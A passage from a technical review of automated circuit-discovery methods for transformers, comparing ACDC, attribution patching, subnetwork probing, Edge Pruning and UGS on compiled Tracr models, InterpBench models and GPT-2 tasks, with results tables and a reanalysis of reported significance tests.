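| IOI | task score | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| Greater-Than | task score | 0.766 | 0.631 | 0.811 |
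| Docstring | task score | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.941 |

ACDC still leads under the KL divergence, so the edge count doesn't explain its advantage on the language tasks. Under the task score, node SP leads on all three, though by only 0.003 on Docstring.

Conmy and colleagues also checked for false positives without a reference circuit, by running the methods on networks with shuffled weights, which should contain no circuit for the task. HISP and SP with zero ablation still found subgraphs that lowered the divergence, and SP with counterfactual ablation did so to some extent. The researchers took this as a sign that these methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. This is a concern for masks because gradient descent will use whatever helps, including accidental effects of random weights.

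According to the course notes in Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, ACDC's results are relatively poor, especially compared with those of subnetwork probing, and the ACDC paper is valuable for the idea of testing automated methods against known circuits. The task-score rows support that view of the results, but the KL rows don't.

### Why ACDC missed the Tracr circuits

ACDC scored 0.679 and 0.200 on the two Tracr programs with counterfactual ablation, and 1.000 on both with zero ablation. The scores differ because some edges in these circuits carry the same signal for every input.

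The xproportion circuit has an attention head that uses the positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. The vector for position 3 is the same in every input, so the edge that carries it has equal original and altered values, z and z′, and removing the edge changes nothing. ACDC deletes the edge because the divergence does not rise. A mask-based method lowers the mask value to 0 because only the size penalty affects it, and EAP gives the edge a score of 0 because z′ − z is 0. All of these methods leave out an edge that the program needs.

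Replacing the signal with zeros removes the position information, which changes the output, so ACDC keeps the edge. Edges outside a compiled circuit have exactly zero effect on the output, so ACDC deletes them all at any threshold above zero and gets a perfect score.

Conmy and colleagues addressed part of the problem by putting random positional embeddings into the altered inputs, because ACDC otherwise recovered none of the components that depend only on position. The scores with counterfactual ablation were still low.

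*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) changes the reference circuit instead. For two Tracr tasks, the paper compares the usual reference with one that includes only the edges required under counterfactual ablation. The second reference leaves out, for example, an edge from the input to an attention head in layer 1, because the positional information it carries never varies. All three algorithms tested recover the second reference perfectly but fall short when compared with the usual one.

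ACDC's 0.200 on reverse shouldn't count as a failure of the search, because the reference included edges that there was no reason to keep. The same applies to node SP's 0.193. Neither figure helps much in choosing between greedy search and masks.

### EAP on the same curves

Syed and colleagues reused the three language tasks and their hand-found circuits to compare EAP with ACDC. They ran ACDC with the KL divergence and separately with the task score, but ran EAP only with the task score. EAP had the highest AUROC on two of the three tasks and the highest average across all three. ACDC with the KL divergence had the highest AUROC on the remaining task.

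"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" didn't rerun node SP or HISP, but cited the earlier finding that ACDC outperformed both and concluded that EAP outperforms all previous methods. That conclusion is reasonable for the two tasks on which EAP beat both versions of ACDC, as long as the set-ups match, because ACDC's best AUROC in the earlier table is higher than node SP's on every language task. It doesn't follow for the task on which EAP lost to ACDC, because node SP could have beaten EAP there too. The study also didn't test a learned mask over edges, so it couldn't show whether EAP's advantage came from its gradients or from scoring edges separately.

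The result surprised Syed and colleagues, since EAP only approximates the effects that ACDC measures. On Docstring, where it was feasible to measure the true effect of ablating each edge, they found the R² of 0.27 already mentioned and a line of best fit suggesting that EAP overstates effects about twofold. The worst outliers were edges from the model's embeddings. When they moved the value of such an edge gradually from the original to the altered one, the score changed quickly at first and then levelled off or reversed. If the first tenth of the way changes the score by 0.1, EAP predicts a total change of 1.0, while the true total might be 0.4. They attribute this to a weighted average of two embeddings being a strange input for the model.

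EAP can still recover a circuit well if the right edges have the largest scores. On IOI, only six edges outside the hand-found circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Edges from Name Mover Heads had mostly negative scores, meaning that ablating them lowers the logit difference. Edges from Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of the correct name, had mostly positive scores. Edges from heads earlier in the circuit, such as the Induction Heads, had scores clustered around zero. EAP therefore seems better at finding the later part of the IOI circuit than the earlier part.

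Attribution patching has one clear advantage over ACDC here: it ranks edges by absolute value, so it can keep those that make the right answer less likely. In Conmy and colleagues' experiments, ACDC never found the Negative Name Movers when maximising the logit difference, and with the KL divergence it found them only at a very low threshold. The resulting circuit had 443 edges and included many heads that the hand analysis hadn't documented. In one run at a higher threshold, all nine heads that ACDC kept belonged to the hand-found circuit, but the negative heads were missing.

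Syed and colleagues also ran EAP first and then ACDC on the edges EAP kept. On Docstring, this gave better combinations of true and false positives than EAP alone, and they recommended it for future work.

A later study also found that ACDC has no advantage in overlap. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) introduces CD-T, which splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen component and a remainder. It measures overlap by node. ACDC's AUROC was no better than the other methods' on any task, and EAP recovered the hand-found circuits slightly less well than CD-T on IOI and Greater-Than. The study did not test any mask-based method.

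### Edge Pruning on compiled and hand-found circuits

Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on the same two Tracr programs, using zero ablation as Conmy and colleagues had. It recovered both circuits perfectly. A mask over edges can therefore match ACDC's score of 1.000, which node SP could not reach because of its edge count.

For xproportion, 720 training steps were enough, with an edge sparsity target of 0.92. For reverse, the penalty was difficult to adjust, and early runs tended to remove too few edges or too many, so Bhaskar and colleagues increased the number of steps to 6,000 and set the target to 1.02. The run still took less than five minutes on one GPU. For both programs, they turned off the linear part of the sparsity penalty, which they had kept in the GPT-2 experiments.

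The correct circuit was known for both programs, so wrong settings could be detected. In a model with an unknown circuit, a user would have only the divergence and the number of edges to judge by. The experiment shows that Edge Pruning can find these circuits, but it is weaker evidence of how often the method would find them with settings chosen in advance. ACDC with zero ablation was easier to configure here because any positive threshold worked.

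Bhaskar and colleagues also compared Edge Pruning and ACDC with the hand-found circuits in GPT-2 small. They counted a node as part of a circuit if the circuit contained any of its edges. On IOI they left out the MLPs, which the hand analysis hadn't covered.

| Task | Edge Pruning, nodes | ACDC, nodes | ACDC, nodes, in Conmy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.826 | 0.811 | 0.880 |
| Greater-Than | 0.925 | 0.960 | 0.890 |

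Edge Pruning scores 0.015 higher than ACDC on IOI and 0.035 lower on Greater-Than. These gaps mean little, since ACDC's own score differs by 0.07 between the two papers on each task, in opposite directions (last column). The papers presumably used different data and defined nodes differently. Overlap with hand-found circuits is no reason to prefer Edge Pruning to ACDC, and the argument for it rests on faithfulness at a given circuit size.

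Bhaskar and colleagues left subnetwork probing (SP) out of their comparison and wrote that Conmy and colleagues had found the other pruning-based methods to perform much worse than ACDC. That exaggerates the difference for node SP on the language tasks, where the edge-level gap under the best settings was about 0.05 and node SP often outperformed ACDC under the task score. Like Syed and colleagues, they treated the 2023 result as settled, so whether an edge mask beats a node mask on these circuits remained unresolved.

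### How far to trust a hand-found circuit

All the AUROCs on language tasks are computed as if the hand-found reference circuit were correct. Conmy and colleagues doubted that it is, and so did others. Syed and colleagues listed the imperfections of hand-found circuits as a source of noise, and Bhaskar and colleagues pointed out that researchers working by hand had studied one ablation at a time, which misses interactions.

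In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) measured the problem for IOI by replacing the output of one GPT-2 small component at a time with that component's output on another input. They recorded how often the model's answer changed over 10,000 samples.

| Nodes | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the hand-found circuit | 2.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
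| Outside it | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

On average, nodes inside the hand-found circuit have larger effects than nodes outside it, so the hand analysis did find something real. But the lower quartile inside the circuit is about the same as the upper quartile outside it, so some nodes outside have larger effects than some inside. These figures exclude the MLP in layer 0, which changed the answer 99.9% of the time and which Wang and colleagues hadn't originally studied.

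A small effect doesn't prove that a head was included in the circuit by mistake, since ablating one head at a time understates the importance of the Backup Name Movers. Large effects outside the circuit are stronger evidence of an error, because they suggest that the reference circuit omits nodes that matter. Those nodes count as false positives when a method finds them.

The docstring task is the clearest case where scoring against a reference circuit penalises better circuits. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had found the reference circuit by hand. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed its edges from their description, then measured the logit difference for it and for several circuits found by ACDC. A higher logit difference means a stronger preference for the right argument name, and a negative one means the circuit prefers a wrong name on average.

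| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the model | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Hand-found reference | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, KL, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, task score, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, KL, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The reference circuit can't do the task. Neither can the 34-edge ACDC circuit, which closely resembles it, yet circuits like this one give ACDC its AUROC of 0.982. The 98-edge circuit works much better, but at least 61 of its edges count as errors. One of the heads ACDC added to the original hand-found set was the first head in layer 1, which Heimersheim and Janiak later added themselves to improve performance.

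The reference circuits for the GPT-2 tasks are better, though still incomplete. The IOI circuit has a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model, and the Greater-Than circuit has a probability difference of 72%, compared with 84%.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes a test showing that an algorithm can score very differently on overlap with a hand-found circuit and on faithfulness to the model's behaviour. The test compares the top 15 nodes that each of six algorithms picks for IOI in GPT-2 small with 15 heads from the hand-found circuit. It measures faithfulness by keeping each algorithm's circuit and setting everything else to zero.

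| Algorithm | Hand-found heads among the top 15 | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP, another variant of EAP | 10 | 0.217 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.709 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.039 |
| CD-T | 0 | 1.000 |

CD-T's circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly by this measure but contains none of the 15 heads, while EAP-GP recovers the most heads and has the second-lowest faithfulness. Yet CD-T slightly beat EAP at recovering the hand-found IOI circuit in the 2024 study, so its overlap score depends heavily on how a study turns its output into a circuit. Similarly, *CircuitKIT* attributes ACDC's low scores to forcing a variable-sized set of edges into a fixed number of nodes, rather than to the search itself.

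### What perfect recovery of a Tracr circuit shows

With a compiled model, the reference circuit is not in doubt, at least once the ablation matches it, but the test is too easy. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of the weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero and that none of its features are in superposition, that is, no two features share the same directions in activation space. In GPT-2 small, nearly every edge has at least a small effect, and the main difficulty is deciding which effects are large enough to keep. Tracr models remove this difficulty because their irrelevant edges have no effect at all under zero ablation.

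Gupta and colleagues tested this by training ordinary-looking transformers to implement the same programs and running ACDC on both these and the compiled models. ACDC's node-level AUROC was at least as high on the compiled model for almost every program, and its edge-level AUROC was at least as high for all but five. They also compared both versions with models trained normally on the same tasks. For this, they ablated whatever ACDC rejected and measured the remaining accuracy over a range of thresholds. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the normally trained models was 0.57 for the compiled models and 0.80 for the ones trained to implement the programs.

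The Tracr results cover only two programs, with 25 edges in total. ACDC and Edge Pruning both recover all the edges perfectly, and node SP finds all the right nodes. A method that failed this test with zero ablation would have a serious problem, but the test can't rank methods that all get perfect scores.

Later work has moved to other tests. Gupta and colleagues trained models that have known circuits but lack Tracr's empty weights. ACDC clearly outperforms node SP on these models, a difference the 2023 curves had left uncertain. For models with unknown circuits, Hanna and colleagues argued for measuring faithfulness instead of overlap, and Bhaskar and colleagues did so in their main experiments. The 2025 MIB benchmark uses both approaches, measuring faithfulness on language models and AUROC on a trained model with a known circuit.

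## Recovery of circuits trained into small transformers

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to contain known circuits. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues wanted models whose circuits are known, as in Tracr models, but whose weights look like those of an ordinary network. For one program, the KL divergence between the model's weight distribution and that of a normally trained transformer was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the InterpBench model.

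### Training a chosen circuit into a model

Training starts with a compiled Tracr model and a new, untrained transformer. The new transformer has up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled model usually has one or two. Gupta and colleagues assign each head in the compiled circuit to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each MLP to the MLP in the same layer. Training has to make each assigned component do the same job as its counterpart and keep the unassigned components from affecting the answer.

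The first of these goals relies on interchange intervention training (IIT), an earlier method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. An interchange intervention runs a model on one input but replaces one component's output with the output that component gives on another input. IIT makes the same swap in the compiled model and the new one, and trains the new one to give the same result.

One of the InterpBench programs computes the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing brackets. Suppose that one head computes each fraction. These are the values at the last position of two inputs:

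| Input | Opening fraction | Closing fraction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( a | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ) ) | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 |

If the compiled model runs on the first input but its opening-bracket head takes its value from the second, the output is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The new model must also output 0 when its assigned head takes its value from the second input. It can't do this just by learning the right answers in some other way, because 0 isn't the right answer to either input.

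IIT never swaps the spare components, so they can still take part in the computation. For example, one spare head could add a copy of the opening fraction to the output while another subtracts it. The two cancel on every input, and swapping an assigned head never reveals them. But replacing only the first spare head's output with its value from the second input would shift the answer by −0.25, even though the supposed circuit doesn't include that head.

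Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss, which swaps the output of a spare component and penalises any departure from the correct answer. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Swap a randomly chosen component of the compiled model and its counterpart in the new model, and update the new model's weights so that the two outputs agree.
2. Swap a randomly chosen spare component of the new model, and update the weights so that the output stays correct.
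3. Run the new model without any swap, and update the weights so that the output is correct.

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until validation accuracy reached 100% on both kinds of swap. When they left out the strictness loss, spare components often affected the output. When they included it, swapping spare components one at a time had almost no effect.

### How well the known circuit holds up

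A component outside the circuit can still contribute a constant, which zero ablation removes but swapping in the component's output from another input preserves. In the bracket model, the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of answers when Gupta and colleagues set its output to zero, but none when they replaced it with its output on another input. In compiled models, by contrast, zero ablation matched the reference circuit and counterfactual ablation didn't. An InterpBench circuit is therefore a fair reference for methods that ablate with activations from other inputs, but a doubtful one for zero ablation.

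Ablating all the spare components together is a harder test, because the strictness loss swapped them one at a time. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all of them with their averages, the 14 main models with categorical outputs had accuracies between 63% and 100%. The other two main models output numbers, and only 0% and 53% of their answers stayed within 0.05 of the original. Gupta and colleagues attribute these errors partly to unusual activations caused by replacing so many components at once. Spare components that back each other up would also cause errors. For the 69 models they added later, the strictness loss swaps each spare component with 50% probability, often several at a time, which discourages such backups.

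The later models seem more dependable. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the reference circuits of ten of them by replacing the activations outside each circuit with activations from other inputs. The circuits gave the full model's answer 97.3% to 100% of the time. The improvement may come from the new training or from using real activations instead of averages, since both changed.

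However, Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of each circuit node rather than only the edges the benchmark lists, because keeping only the listed edges can lose contributions that the model relies on. The training swaps test the nodes and constrain the edges only indirectly. If a method keeps an unlisted edge, that edge counts as a false positive even if it is useful. Edge-level scores on InterpBench are therefore less certain than the phrase "known circuit" suggests, though much more certain than scores against a hand-found circuit.

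### Five methods on sixteen models

Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, node and edge subnetwork probing (SP), EAP and EAP-IG on the 16 main models, and computed an edge-level AUROC for each. They varied the threshold for ACDC and the size penalty for both kinds of SP, and averaged gradients over ten points for EAP-IG. They merged each head's query, key and value inputs before scoring, because training had constrained only whole heads. For node SP, they counted every edge between two kept nodes, as Conmy and colleagues had done.

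ACDC and subnetwork probing used the KL divergence as their objective on the 14 categorical tasks and squared distance on the two numerical tasks. The two attribution methods used absolute error on the numerical tasks and, on the categorical tasks, the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the model gives the right answer a probability of 1.

ACDC did best overall, with EAP-IG and edge SP close behind. Node SP was clearly worse, and plain EAP came last. Gupta and colleagues compared each pair of methods with a p-value and an effect size called A12. A12 is the probability that a randomly chosen AUROC from the first method is higher than a randomly chosen one from the second, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. On the scale in the paper, an effect is small from 0.56, medium from 0.64 and large from 0.71. In this table, the order of some pairs is reversed so that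 the stronger method usually comes first:

| First method | Second method | p-value | A12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| ACDC | Edge SP | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| ACDC | Node SP | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| ACDC | EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Edge SP | EAP-IG | 0.31 | 0.486 |
| Edge SP | Node SP | 0.016 | 0.645 |
| Edge SP | EAP | 0.00003 | 0.887 |
| EAP-IG | Node SP | 0.001 | 0.684 |
| EAP-IG | EAP | 0.0006 | 0.889 |
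| Node SP | EAP | 0.0002 | 0.844 |

The paper concludes that ACDC is substantially better than both node SP and edge SP. That seems right for node SP, although some of the gap comes from how edges are counted. The effect size doesn't support the same conclusion for edge SP. An A12 of 0.541 is too low to count as even a small effect, and it is lower than the 0.555 between ACDC and EAP-IG, which the paper treats as equally good. Elsewhere the paper describes edge SP as a close third.

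### Which test produced the p-values

The p-value of 0.028 is surprisingly low for such a small effect. The paper names the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney U-test, which treats the two sets of 16 AUROCs as separate samples. Its result follows almost entirely from A12, so it is easy to recompute:

- U = 0.541 × 16 × 16 ≈ 138.5
- Expected U if there is no difference = 128
- Standard deviation of U = √(16 × 16 × 33 / 12) ≈ 26.5
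- z = (138.5 − 128) / 26.5 ≈ 0.4, which gives p ≈ 0.7

This calculation and the ones below are not in the paper. They suggest that the published p-values come from a different test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. That test compares the two methods model by model, ranks the differences by size, and adds up the ranks for the models on which each method did better. With 16 models, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^16, or 0.000031. This matches the published value for edge SP against EAP, whereas the unpaired test would give about 0.0002.

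A paired test, which compares the two methods on each model, is a sensible choice here because some circuits are harder than others for every method to find. The exact p-value, 0.028417, is consistent with ACDC and edge SP tying on six models and differing on ten, with the ranks of edge SP's wins adding up to only 6 out of 55. Edge SP would then have won on one to three models and ACDC on seven to nine. One of edge SP's wins would be the model that checks whether a word has an odd or even number of letters, where every method except EAP beat ACDC.

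So ACDC's lead over edge SP was probably small but fairly consistent. The evidence for that consistency is weak, because the table contains ten comparisons, and a standard correction for that number lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The p-value of 0.028 no longer passes, but the difference between ACDC and node SP is still significant. ACDC and EAP-IG didn't differ significantly, but that doesn't show they are equally good, since 16 models may be too few to detect a modest gap.

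The 16 models also provide less information than their number suggests. In eight of them, every node in the circuit has the same measured effect under all three kinds of ablation that Gupta and colleagues tried, probably because each of these circuits has only one component. The tasks of these eight models, such as labelling an emoji as positive, negative or neutral, can all be done by looking up each token separately. Any reasonable method should find such a circuit, which could explain the six ties.

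In a circuit this small, one edge can greatly change the AUROC. If a method ranks one edge of a two-edge circuit first and the other halfway down the list, the AUROC is about 0.75. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counted individual errors on 16 InterpBench models. EAP-IG missed an average of 1.65 edges of the reference circuit per model. Missed edges made up about 75% of its errors, so it got only about 2.2 edges wrong per model.

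### Small gradients as an explanation

Gupta and colleagues suggested that EAP and subnetwork probing did worse than ACDC because both methods depend on gradients. The researchers inspected the models and found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models to 100% on both kinds of swap. ACDC is unaffected because it ablates each edge and measures the effect.

This explanation fits EAP's results. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the right answer's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The gradient is −0.4 when p is 0.6, but only −0.0001 when p is 0.9999. EAP takes all its gradients from the original inputs, where the model is most certain. EAP-IG takes gradients at intermediate points, where the model is less certain, and it did much better.

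But small gradients would harm EAP's ranking only if they shrank unevenly across inputs, since dividing every gradient by a thousand leaves the edges in the same order. For example, if p is 0.9999 on 99 inputs and 0.9 on one, the logit gradients add up to about 0.01 for the 99 inputs and 0.1 for the other. EAP's ranking could then depend mostly on that one input. Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether this happened.

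The explanation is less convincing for subnetwork probing. A mask-based method takes its gradients while many edges are partly or fully ablated, so it also moves away from the point where the model is most certain. Edge SP depends on gradients as much as node SP does, yet it came close to ACDC. The difference between edge SP and node SP seems to be due more to the false positives that node SP gets when edges are counted.

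### A second run on more varied circuits

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise circuits across many models, and reran the same five methods for comparison. After merging each head's inputs, they found that 48 of the InterpBench models had the same circuit as one of eight others. They then built a test set of 16 models with no such duplicates, 15 from InterpBench and one they trained in the same way. The reference circuits have between 2 and 66 edges, with a median of 18, so this test is harder than the original.

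The table shows the results for the five older methods. Precision is the share of a circuit's edges that belong to the reference circuit, and recall is the share of the reference circuit's edges that the circuit contains. Both are for circuits with no more edges than the reference. The last column is the circuit–model distance, which is 0 if the circuit's faithfulness is 1 at every size and grows as faithfulness departs from 1. It doesn't use the reference circuit.

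| Method | AUROC (median) | Precision (median) | Recall (median) | Circuit–model distance (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| Edge SP | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.047 |
| Node SP | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.138 |

ACDC and EAP-IG lead again, but the gap between ACDC and edge SP is now much larger. This gap is unlikely to come from how the curves were drawn, since ACDC and edge SP each had 16 settings. It therefore supports ranking ACDC above edge SP better than the original p-value did. However, the 16 penalties may not have suited edge SP as well as the 16 thresholds suited ACDC.

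Plain EAP does far better than in the original test, where it lost to edge SP on every model. Its median AUROC is now 0.105 higher than edge SP's. This counts against the small-gradient explanation, because the later InterpBench models also give the intended result on more than 99% of swaps. EAP's mean AUROC is only 0.896, well below its median, so it still does badly on some models. Different circuits, objectives or ways of handling the scores could all have contributed, and neither paper separates their effects.

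The comparison between EAP and edge SP also depends on how the AUROC was computed. EAP's curve has a point for every distinct edge score, while edge SP's has one for each of its 16 penalties. For their main results, Tan and colleagues instead computed the AUROC from circuits of the same ten sizes for every method. EAP-IG then has the highest median AUROC, and ACDC drops below 0.946, the score of the network they trained.

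They also tested another learned mask, adapted from PGExplainer. It trains a small network to compute each edge's mask value from features of the edge's weights, rather than learning each value separately, so edges with similar weights get similar values. Its median AUROC is 0.950 with the ten fixed sizes and 0.887 with all thresholds. The second figure is slightly better than edge SP's 0.855, but this mask's circuit–model distance is 0.105, more than twice edge SP's. Sharing parameters between edges may therefore help a mask find the intended circuit while making it worse at preserving the model's behaviour.

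### Behaviour without the right edges

Edge SP almost matches ACDC on circuit–model distance and is slightly better than EAP-IG, but its AUROC is more than 0.1 lower than theirs. So Edge SP's circuits behave like the full model even though they include fewer of the intended edges. EAP has a high AUROC but the worst circuit–model distance of the five methods.

The objective could be part of the reason, since a mask's loss does not favour the intended circuit over another of the same size that works equally well. Geng and colleagues tested whether the wrong circuit can have a lower KL divergence than the right one even when no search method is involved. They made same-size variants of the ten InterpBench reference circuits by replacing some edges with edges from outside the circuit. Then they checked whether the circuit with the lower KL divergence in each pair also matched the full model's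 answers more often on new inputs.

When ablation used activations from other inputs, KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher in 0% to 9.3% of the pairs that included the reference, depending on the task. These mistakes were minor, lowering agreement with the model by at most 0.34 percentage points on average. With zero ablation, the error rate reached 77%, and on one task the average drop in agreement was 61 points. This fits other evidence that zero ablation is unsuitable for these models.

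This suggests that the KL divergence usually distinguishes the reference circuit from random alterations of it. A mask-based method is a tougher test because it searches for circuits with a low divergence and few edges, so it could find alternatives that random alterations would almost never produce. But ACDC minimises the same divergence and recovers the intended edges better, so the objective can't fully explain the difference. ACDC may stay closer to the intended circuit because it deletes edges one at a time, whereas Edge SP moves through mixtures of partly ablated edges that the model never encountered in training.

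### UGS on the IOI model

UGS wasn't part of either comparison. Its result comes from MIB, where Mueller and colleagues included one InterpBench model, the one trained on the simplified IOI circuit. These are some of the edge-level AUROCs:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| UGS | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |

UGS scores well above the random ranking and about level with EAP. The random ranking is 0.06 away from the expected 0.5, and the scores of UGS, EAP and EAP-IG-inputs are all within 0.03 of each other, so their order means very little. Only EAP-IG-activations has a larger lead, and even a gap of 0.07 on one model could disappear on another. In Gupta and colleagues' test, ACDC was the best method overall but did worse than three of the other four on one model.

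The IOI model has six layers with four heads each, and its circuit has three steps. The first detects a repeated name, the second passes this information on, and the third raises the logits of all the other names. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step to an entire layer instead of a single head, so training determined what the layer should do but not how to divide the step among its heads. If one head ended up performing most of a step, a sparse mask would keep that head and drop the others in its layer. The dropped heads' edges would then count as missed when the mask is compared with a reference circuit that includes the whole layer.

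MIB also ranks edges by UGS's trained probabilities, so a low AUROC could reflect a poor ranking even if UGS had chosen a good circuit. Testing UGS on the more varied set of circuits, with a separate run for each size penalty, would give a better comparison with ACDC and edge SP. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

Edge Pruning seems to have no published results on InterpBench either. Edge SP is the closest substitute, but Edge Pruning's node masks and target size could change which edges it keeps. Edge Pruning's perfect scores on the two Tracr programs don't show how well it would do on InterpBench, because the Tracr test was much easier.

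## Faithfulness at equal circuit size

Ordinary language models have no known circuit to recover, so comparisons on them usually measure how closely a circuit of a given size reproduces the full model's behaviour. Researchers run each method at many settings and plot the KL divergence from the full model against the number of edges kept. A method with a lower curve has less divergence at the same circuit size and needs fewer edges to reach the same divergence. Learned masks have done better in most of these comparisons, but the teams that ran them had usually developed the best-performing mask themselves.

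### Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and plain EAP on IOI, Greater-Than and gendered pronouns. In the pronoun task, the model should continue "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They ran IOI in two versions, one with a single sentence template and one with 30. Edges outside the circuit carried activations from a sentence with the same template but different names or years. Earlier studies had tested circuits on the same examples that they used to find them, so Bhaskar and colleagues set aside separate test examples:

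| Task | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, one template | 50 | 50 |
| IOI, 30 templates | 200 | 36,084 |
| Greater-Than | 150 | 12,240 |
| Gendered pronouns | 150 | 378 |

The size of Edge Pruning's advantage depended on the task. On one-template IOI and gendered pronouns, its larger circuits were about as faithful as those from ACDC and EAP, and its smaller ones were slightly more faithful. On 30-template IOI and Greater-Than, its circuits were much more faithful than those from either method, especially at small sizes. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that a single template, or a choice between two pronouns, makes a task simple enough for greedy search and gradient estimates to work well. Edge Pruning's circuits also had the best logit or probability differences on all four tasks. On Greater-Than, EAP performed better than ACDC for very small circuits, and still did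 respectably with 99.5% of the edges removed.

Bhaskar and colleagues then varied the number of training examples for 30-template IOI, with every method keeping about 3.4% of the edges, or roughly 1,100. These are the KL divergences:

| Training examples | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.92 | 3.47 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.88 | 3.66 | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | too slow to run | 3.78 | 0.20 |

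A circuit that split its probability evenly between the two names would have a divergence of 0.69 from a model that was certain of the right one. ACDC's circuits had a higher divergence than that, and EAP's had a far higher one. More data didn't help EAP, so noise from too few examples wasn't the cause.

EAP can do poorly here even though Syed and colleagues found it better than ACDC at identifying hand-found circuits, because a circuit can contain many of the right edges and still fail if an early one is missing. On IOI, EAP gave low scores to edges from the earlier heads, which may be why its circuits failed.

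The paper's best-known result is that Edge Pruning needs 2.65 times fewer edges than ACDC on 30-template IOI. Its circuit with 98.8% of the edges removed (about 390 left) was as faithful as ACDC's with 96.8% removed (about 1,040 left). However, both circuits probably diverge fairly far from the model, since ACDC's circuits of about this size scored 0.92 in the table above. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many edges each method needs for a circuit that closely follows the model.

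Chance variation between runs doesn't explain the gap. Over 12 random seeds, Edge Pruning's divergence on IOI stayed between about 0.265 and 0.305, with around 97.3% of the edges removed. Its smallest circuits are much less faithful, though. On gendered pronouns, divergence rose from about 0.06 with roughly 1,040 edges to 0.49 with about 70, and the smaller circuit ranked the correct pronoun above the wrong one only 55% of the time.

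### Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They trained one circuit on prompts with only an instruction and another on prompts with three worked examples, using 3,840 expressions for training and holding out 3,070 for testing.

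| Prompt | Edges kept | Model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Same answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1,041 | 82% | 79.25% | 90% |
| Three worked examples | 1,464 | 89.25% | 87.25% | 91.25% |

Both circuits leave out more than 99.96% of the model's 3.87 million edges. Their sparsity is far higher than that of the GPT-2 circuits mostly because the full graph is larger. A circuit of 1,041 edges in GPT-2 small would have a sparsity of 96.8%.

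The difference in accuracy understates how often the instruction-only circuit disagrees with the model. The circuit loses 2.75 points of accuracy but disagrees with the model on 10% of the expressions, because it also gets some right that the model gets wrong. Random guessing would agree with the model about half the time, since there are only two possible answers.

The two circuits share 653 edges, over 1,700 times as many as expected by chance. With only those edges, the model is 72.5% and 68.25% accurate on the two kinds of prompt, so training seems to have found edges that the model uses for both.

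Bhaskar and colleagues ran no baseline on this model. ACDC would have needed millions of forward passes, but EAP needs only a few per batch. The experiment shows that mask training can find a small working circuit in a model of this size, but without a baseline we can't tell whether attribution patching would have found one too.

### UGS under four kinds of ablation

Li and Janson compared UGS with HCGS (their version of edge SP), ACDC and EAP on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks in GPT-2 small. They repeated the comparison with mean, counterfactual and optimal ablation, and with ablation that replaces activations with those from a randomly chosen input. UGS had the lowest divergence at any given circuit size on both tasks and under all four kinds of ablation.

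On IOI with counterfactual ablation, UGS found a circuit of 385 edges with a divergence of 0.220. That is 52% fewer edges than ACDC's smallest circuit with a similar divergence, which implies that ACDC's had about 800. At about 385 edges, ACDC's best circuit had a divergence of around 0.42, nearly twice that of UGS.

​

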